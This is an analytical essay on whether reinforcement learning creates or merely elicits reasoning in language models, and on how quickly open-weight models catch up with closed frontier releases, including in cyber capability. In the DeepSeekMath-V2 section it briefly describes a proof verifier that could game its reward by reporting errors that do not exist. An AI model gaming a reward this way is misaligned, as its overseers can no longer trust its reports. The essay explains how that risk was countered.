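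They then trained the habits into Llama through further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in checking and backtracking. Llama again caught up with Qwen. The same larger Qwen model had rewritten both this text and a control set with few such habits. The control set did not help, so exposure to Qwen's writing does not explain the result.

This experiment is better evidence than a word count because the team changed the models' habits and saw the results change. However, it covers only one number puzzle, Countdown, and models with 3 billion parameters. It also doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities or creates new ones, since pretraining supplied the habits but the models became much better at Countdown only during reinforcement learning. The experiment does offer a reason why teams that rebuilt R1 from Qwen models had such an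 easy start, and perhaps why DeepSeek's first small models failed.

### Many attempts instead of one

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, offers a more direct test.

In a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

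| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model looks more than seven times as good when each model gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one. If training had created new ability, the trained model should stay ahead no matter how many attempts both models get.

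*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. The same happened in programming, in mathematics with images, and with the *DAPO* team's 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

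They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and measured how its scores changed during training. The problems below come from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
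| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, the model improved mostly on problems it had trained on. The drop in score at 256 attempts is only three to five points, so these figures are stronger evidence that training added nothing new than that it removed much of what the model could already do.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, since an AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000 and some models got 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K's school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. Some correct answers were guesses, but guessing does not seem to have favoured the base model.

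Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and the pass@1 scores on new problems were all between 23.8% and 28.1%. The choice of algorithm therefore made little difference, at least at this scale. They also found that a model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation did extend what the smaller model could solve. This suggests that OpenAI had better reason to hide o1's reasoning than to keep its algorithm secret.

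The comparison is limited as evidence about R1 because the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters and the team's own run lasted 450 steps, while R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. DeepSeek found much the same pattern in *DeepSeekMath*, where training left pass@k unchanged, but that was also a short run on a small model.

### Random rewards and memorised tests

If training only draws out abilities the model already has, the reward may hardly need to be correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *DeepSeekMath*) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on 500 MATH problems. The researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps with five different rewards.

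| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the 21.4 points must come from something the model could already do. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which favours whatever the model already tends to write. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has clipping bounds of 0.72 and 1.08. No probability can reach 1.08, so only the lower bound applies, and it blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. Over many random updates, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both bounds, so it has no such advantage.

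Qwen2.5-Math already tended to work through problems by writing Python code, without running it. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% under the misleading rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed fixed, an increase from 65% to 90% would have raised the score by about eight points, from 49.4% to 57.6%. The switch to code therefore seems to explain less than half of the coin-flip gain.

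Prompting may explain much of the rest. Liu and colleagues found that the same model scored 50.6% on MATH with Qwen's standard prompt and 69.0% when given only the question. The coin-flip training brought it to 70.8%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt raised the model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat gains that require no training. By that standard, even training with correct rewards, which reached 78.5%, added only about three points, though the test conditions in these studies may not match exactly.

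Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have memorized the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each MATH problem. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, often without having seen the question itself. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a set of problems published after the model's release. It completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025.

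Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. The model trained with correct rewards also passed what the team took to be its base model's ceiling. But they measured that ceiling with only 16 attempts, fewer than base models usually needed to overtake trained ones in Yue and colleagues' tests, so this is only modest evidence of new ability. Shao and colleagues' own results also point to the danger of relying on old tests. On the newer AIME 2025, their weak and misleading rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

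Random rewards mostly failed outside the Qwen family. On Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they barely improved scores or lowered them, while correct rewards still helped. Memorised test answers cannot fully explain the results. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that misleading rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, though the model almost never reasoned in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the memorisation explanation, while *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports it by tracing how training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers inside Qwen. In *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), Gupta and Joshi still considered the cause unresolved.

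These findings cast doubt on the smaller reproductions rather than on R1. R1-Zero started from a different base model, and R1 did nearly as well on AIME 2025 as on the 2024 exam. SimpleRL, however, reported its gains on MATH and AIME 2024 using a Qwen mathematics model, the combination most exposed to contamination. Research on the question has the same weakness, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used Qwen.

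### Whether longer training adds ability

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training on many kinds of task, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Average scores would also rise if reinforcement learning only elicited abilities the model already had, so these gains alone cannot refute that explanation. Where the gains occurred is better evidence. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that an earlier NVIDIA study had extended what a model could solve on puzzles where its base model did poorly, while the gains in mathematics, which is common in pretraining text, are easier to attribute to elicitation.

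*RL Grokking Recipe* also tested whether reinforcement learning can add ability, using synthetic problems designed to require strategies that the model had not learned. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model's pass rate on one family of these problems reached 100%. This is the clearest sign that reinforcement learning can add ability. It is less clear how often ordinary mathematics training does so, because researchers designed these problems to make any new ability easy to see.

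More training steps alone eventually stop helping. NVIDIA later reported that its gains had levelled off, and turned to sampling many more attempts per question. Yue and colleagues had found that raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 during training slightly improved the trained model's results over many tries, though the base model still overtook it.

The most detailed work from 2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues, finds both effects in one model family. The team split the internal activity of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into components people can interpret. About ten components changed substantially with reinforcement learning, and those that grew stronger mostly went with arithmetic signs, step breaks and mathematical formatting. When the team artificially boosted them in the model before reinforcement learning,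 the share of answers that were both right and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share with the right answer in any format changed much less, so most of the early gain was in presentation.

After another 2,000 training steps, the share of right answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. That looks like better reasoning, though the higher average could again come from using existing ability more reliably. A separate test used 29 school word problems that a similar model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the version from before reinforcement learning solved all 29.

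The dispute is not settled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues, but the results conflict less than the titles suggest. Short runs on small models mostly make existing solutions more reliable, while long runs on tasks that pretraining hardly covered can produce new ones. R1-Zero's run was long and its base model strong, so it could have done both. A comparison of V3-Base and R1-Zero over hundreds of attempts at new problems is still missing.

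The elicitation results matter most for judging how much o1's secret was worth. Any laboratory with a good enough base model could probably have unlocked much of what OpenAI had, and more than one algorithm would have worked. Newer techniques that extend a model's abilities, rather than elicit ones it already has, might stay exclusive for longer.

### Reasoning text in later training data

o1 may have changed the base models. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that V3-Base's mathematical and programming text had exposed it to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which let the model propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to sort. None of that text came from o1, which appeared after V3-Base's knowledge cutoff.

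Later models could train on much more reasoning text, including the 350,000 R1 solutions that Hugging Face published. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 1.75 billion tokens, about 200 times the amount that changed Llama's response to training in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. This comparison overstates the likely effect, because Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on their text in a single block just before reinforcement learning. Spread through a pretraining run as large as V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the R1 solutions would make up about 0.01% of the data.

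Still, a base model that had read thousands of examples of checking and backtracking would probably need less training to use these techniques and would find right answers sooner. Part of the speed of later replications would then come from the spread of reasoning text rather than from a better understanding of the method. This concern mostly doesn't apply to the first reproductions of R1, because nearly all of them started from Qwen2.5, which came out too soon after o1-preview for its pretraining data to include much text from o1.

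A developer could measure the effect by pretraining one model on text from before September 2024 and another on the same text plus later web pages, then applying the same reinforcement learning to both. None of the studies described here did this.

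## How long open models took to catch up with later frontier releases

R1's 130-day delay was ordinary compared with later releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far several flagship open-weight models trailed the best proprietary ones on the day their weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
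| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The five lags average 107 days, so R1 took slightly longer than average. The list does not cover the 18 months after R1, and five well-known models are too few to show whether lags are getting shorter.

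### How to measure a lag

Raschka used the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis created to put models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

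Raschka also describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind. This count includes the 64 days Moonshot took to catch up and the 29 days from K3.1 Pro's release to 3 December, when Raschka published the article. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on that date, so the 93 days measure how far behind the frontier a user of open weights was.

The second kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If a new open model comes out every T days, and each is L days behind at release, the average lag over time is L + T/2 days. With a lag of 64 days at release and a new model every 120 days, the average is 124 days.

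Raschka's figure for R1 equals the time from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to R1's release, but on the day of the announcement customers could use only o1-preview and o1-mini. Either Raschka dated the full o1 to its announcement, or one of those two models scored at least as high as R1 on the Progress Index.

The choice of starting date and matching score can matter even more, as OpenAI's o3 shows. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI gives it 147.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If a near match counts, open developers caught up 100 days after o3's release, when a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July 2025. The uncertainty in Qwen3's score easily covers the difference. If the score must be at least as high as o3's, they caught up with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January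 2026. That was 286 days after o3's release and 403 days after its announcement.

### Average lags and lags in cybersecurity

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which is a lenient standard. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

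Epoch AI also starts counting later than Raschka. Suppose a closed model scores 100 on 1 January, a clearly better one follows on 1 March, and an open model scores 100 on 1 May. Raschka would count 120 days from 1 January. As Epoch AI describes its method, it would start on 28 February, the last day 100 was still the top score, and count 62 days.

Epoch AI's estimate is longer for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the result as comparing "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months before. If the gap is counted back from October, it includes some time after GLM-5.3's release, since the model was already out in August.

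In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because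 it lacks a particular hacking skill.

Several other groups tested GLM-5.2, so it shows how much the choice of test affects the result. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also quotes Z.ai's claim about the model's coding ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index, another composite score from Artificial Analysis.

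| Who measured | What they measured | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | At most 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

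The developer's own claim gives the shortest lag, and the long simulated attacks give the longest. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, also vary. AISI found it five months behind on the separate tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall. On AISI's 32-step range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months therefore understates V4 Pro's lag on that test.

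The sources also disagree about whether open models are catching up. AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag than its earlier average of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. Both could be right, because AISI measured only cybersecurity.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April 2026. Anthropic had given that model only to selected defenders, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that such models "have now arrived". It found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. The limited release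 had given defenders a head start of a few months, about as long as R1 took to follow o1.

### A cycle of jumps and catching up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that the gap between open and frontier models moves in cycles. In this account, a frontier laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, and other laboratories then identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap, partly through distillation. The next advance starts a new era, and open developers fall behind again.

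Cloutier and colleagues tested models from each era on benchmarks important at the time. They set the best result on each benchmark to 100, scaled the others accordingly, and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open developers took to match the closed model that began each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
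| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in Raschka's list, but here it ends a wait of about 17 months. Raschka starts from an open model and finds when a closed one first reached its level, which for Llama was 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Cloutier and colleagues start from a closed model and find when an open one first reached it. By July 2024, Llama had gone well past GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 86 to its 75.7. Their method can therefore show a long delay even when the open model far exceeds the old target, while Raschka's takes the open model's full level into account.

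R1 also looks slower to catch up here. It trailed OpenAI's model by 12.1 points at first, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version released on 28 May 2025. The reasoning benchmarks included AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialised academic questions. R1 was weaker at science and factual recall, so it should trail by more on a broader set of tests than on AIME alone.

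Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era, but the evidence is weak. They compare only three eras, whose boundaries they chose with hindsight. They began the agent era with Claude Opus 4.5 because of its reliability, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. Open developers took six months to match GPT-5.2, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. The reasoning figure is also uncertain. It runs from 12 September 2024, but if the benchmarks compared R1 with the full o1, which customers got in December, open developers caught up less than six months after its release.

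What happened with o1 fits the broader account of jumps followed by catching up. Scores alone cannot show whether rivals catch up by working out the original advance, but two later cases, in which the leading companies again kept their methods secret, give some evidence.

### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and most of them ask for a proof. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Neither company published its training method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

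R1's recipe did not cover this task, because a proof has no final answer for a program to check.

About four months later, in November 2025, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that also solved five of the six problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They first had mathematicians grade proofs as complete (1), sound with minor gaps (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a model that lists a proof's issues and predicts its grade.

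A verifier rewarded only for giving the right grade can justify a low grade by reporting errors that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real, and included that model's judgement in the verifier's reward. The second model's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Next, DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. If s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ the grade the model gives itself, and m the quality of its self-assessment, a correctly formatted response earns

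R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m.

A fundamentally flawed proof receives a reward of 0 if the model rates it as perfect, and 0.24 if the model rates it as a failure and explains the flaws accurately. For a proof with minor gaps, the reward is 0.62 if the model assesses it accurately and at most 0.50 if the model rates it as perfect. This encourages the model to look for its own mistakes, and the reward is highest when it fixes them before answering.

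DeepSeek had rejected learned graders of reasoning for R1, partly because retraining them takes extra resources. It used one for proofs anyway, and as the proof writer improved, it kept retraining this verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. In the last two rounds, repeated checks by the models replaced human graders entirely.

The Olympiad result also required a lot of computation at answer time. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and had the model check each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks in all. It then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

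The case supports the idea of a cycle, since an open developer matched a result achieved by secret methods in about the time R1 had taken. It gives less support to the idea that rivals reverse-engineer the leader's advance. Shao and colleagues present their own way of grading proofs, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind can tell how closely it resembles those companies' methods. DeepSeek's test was also easier in one respect, because the problems and their solutions had been public for four months. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs.

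With suitable prompts, the public models of July 2025 could also write most of the IMO 2025 proofs, so the closed companies' result did not depend entirely on secret training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), first posted that month, reports solving five of the six problems by prompting models that anyone could pay to use to check and revise their solutions repeatedly. The method worked with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-5. Picking the best of 32 solutions, without these revisions, gave the same models scores between 21.4% and 38.1%.

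Release dates are a poor basis for measuring this lag because the experimental models were not on sale in July, so the four months run from their announcement. Customers of closed models could get a similar result almost immediately with the right prompts, while users of open-weight models had to wait until November.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes. It runs inside a program called a harness, which gives it tools and returns the results. Anthropic made its agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues credit it as the first successful combination of a model and a harness.

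Their figure of 4.8 months for the agent era comes from four benchmarks covering terminal work, web research, customer service for a bank and software engineering. They preferred newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have memorised.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure by another route. It uses measurements by the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. For closed models this length has doubled about every 5.5 months, so the lag is

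5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Open developers caught up on agent benchmarks about as quickly as DeepSeek had caught up with o1, but it is less clear what they had to discover. The main unknown with o1 was the reward, whereas a good agent depends on its training tasks, its harness and a lot of practical engineering. Cloutier and colleagues do not show which of these rivals copied, which they worked out themselves, or how much came from distillation.

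The 4.8-month figure also depends on counting from November 2025, six months after Claude Code's general release. Counting from May would mean comparing open models with the Claude model available then, and Cloutier and colleagues don't say when an open model matched it.

Benchmark scores also don't measure everything that makes an agent useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

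### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 include a private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language.

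| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6% | 100.0% | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 is by far the largest on the private test. GLM-5.2 may have been tuned to the public benchmarks, or the private test may be harder. Both models score near the top of the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a gap. On ExploitBench, which is public but hard, GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. Telling the two explanations apart would require a public and a private test of equal difficulty. Either way, GLM-5.2 looks closer to the frontier on the easier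 public benchmarks than it is on harder work.

Practical tests also tend to favour closed models. On a benchmark of professional work cited by Mozilla, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. On a test that required finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

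How far Kimi K3 lagged depends heavily on the task. Raschka's general index put it 95 days behind at release, and it was roughly level with closed models in terminal work. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models in hacking ability.

Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Raschka and Epoch AI acknowledge that their methods leave these out. Cloutier and colleagues considered how much this could matter for Mythos, treating Claude Fable 5 as its public release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic had it for 114 days before Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that, so its lag would be 289 days if counted from the end of Mythos's training.

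That count is somewhat unfair to Amazon, which must also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it. Developers have held models back before. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training, almost twice the delay assumed for Mythos. Unreleased models are therefore a good reason to think all the published lags are too short, but they don't by themselves explain why some recent lags are shorter than the old ones.

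## Secret techniques, compute and talent as sources of a lead

Open developers have repeatedly caught up within months, even with models whose makers hid their methods. The replication of o1 is the best-documented case, and it seems to support a simple argument:

1. OpenAI kept o1's method secret.
2. Rivals matched o1 within months.
3. Therefore secrecy gained OpenAI only a few months.

If this is right, a company or country that wants a lasting lead needs something other than secrets, such as compute or talent. But OpenAI kept only part of its method secret, and some of the delay would have happened even if it had published everything.

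### What OpenAI kept secret

A company with a new technique can hide the fact that the goal is reachable, the main idea, the detailed recipe, or the practical know-how that makes the recipe work. With o1, OpenAI hid only the recipe and the know-how.

| What a company can hide | What it was for o1 | When outsiders had it |
|---|---|---|
| That the goal is reachable | Long reasoning raises scores enormously | 12 September 2024, from OpenAI |
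| The main idea | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | 12 September 2024, from OpenAI, with precedents since 2022 |
| The detailed recipe | The reward, the algorithm, whether to use search | January 2025, when DeepSeek and Moonshot published working versions |
| Practical know-how | Settings, software, choice of problems | Bit by bit, through spring 2025 |

Knowing that the goal was reachable may have helped rivals most. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes Sam Altman, who wrote in December 2024 that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new without knowing whether it will work. It also cites the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thought OpenAI's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting" for its rivals because it led them to set up teams dedicated to replication.

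OpenAI had kept that knowledge to itself for much longer than four months. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* traces OpenAI's reasoning models to a team called MathGen, where Hunter Lightman worked on competition mathematics after joining the company in 2022. Ten months passed between the first press reports of Q* and the announcement of o1, and no other company released a comparable model in that time. This suggests that hiding a result protects a lead better than hiding only the method used to get it, although the ten months include OpenAI's own development work and so don't measure the effect of secrecy alone.

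In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a wartime example that supports the same point. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941 Walther Bothe, working for the German project, measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The Germans had no published figure to check his result against and chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong turn.

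The teams that built search trees in late 2024 also took a wrong approach because someone else had withheld a result. But they knew from o1 that some method worked, so DeepSeek had good reason to try another one when tree search failed. Bothe's colleagues had no sign that graphite was worth testing again.

The main idea behind o1, combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning, was hardly secret. Sequoia Capital called this combination "a holy grail for many leading AI labs" when introducing its interview with the o1 team. Outsiders lacked the version that worked and the skill to run it. *DAPO* reports that a first attempt with plain GRPO fell 17 points short of DeepSeek's result, which shows that know-how still mattered after the recipe was public.

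### How many rivals matched o1

DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1 in mathematics and programming in January 2025, but most well-funded laboratories had released nothing comparable. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, noted that DeepSeek had publicly matched o1 before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Release dates may understate what those companies could do. Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost every leading laboratory had a model at o1's level internally. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, OpenAI's secrecy delayed one of its strongest competitors by about two weeks at most, and the 130 days measure only how long the public had to wait for an open model.

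A secret also has to hold against the fastest rival. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of working out a method within 130 days, independently of one another. On average only two succeed, but the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

If one laboratory succeeds and publishes its method, as DeepSeek did, the laboratories that failed learn it too. R1 is therefore good evidence that o1's method was hard to keep exclusive, but much weaker evidence that a typical laboratory could have found it.

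### How much of the delay came from secrecy

Measuring the effect of secrecy requires estimating how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had published its recipe. Even with R1's recipe, Mistral took about five months to release its own reasoning model, longer than DeepSeek had taken without OpenAI's. A team that knows what to do still needs time to collect problems, write software and run the training.

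DeepSeek also needed V3-Base, which it finished only near the end of 2024. Even with full instructions from OpenAI in September, it could not have produced R1 in its final form before then. OpenAI's secrecy about its method may therefore have delayed R1 by only a few weeks, though it led the university teams to spend months on misdirected work.

Hiding the recipe probably gained OpenAI less than 130 days against DeepSeek. Hiding the result as well might have gained far more, but OpenAI gave that up when it announced o1. The conclusion that secrecy gained OpenAI "only months" may therefore overstate what hiding the recipe gained and understate what hiding both could have gained.

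Epoch AI describes a similar case in biology. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The outline was enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the remaining gap roughly reflects what DeepMind had withheld, though RoseTTAFold also used about half as much compute.

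### Liang, Aschenbrenner and Amodei on what protects a lead

Two months before o1's release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the advantages of closed methods "temporary" and said that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. In the July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang argued that DeepSeek's protection was its team, which accumulates know-how and becomes an organisation able to innovate.

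Liang thought some leads could last. "There are no secrets in technology," Liang said, "but replication requires time and cost." In Liang's example, others could in theory copy Nvidia's chips, but by the time a new team had done so, Nvidia would have moved on to the next generation. On this view, a leader stays ahead by producing the next advance and loses little by publishing the last one. Liang had a motive for saying so, since DeepSeek publishes its work and uses openness to attract researchers. But Liang also named the bans on advanced chips, rather than money, as DeepSeek's main constraint, a problem that talent alone could not solve.

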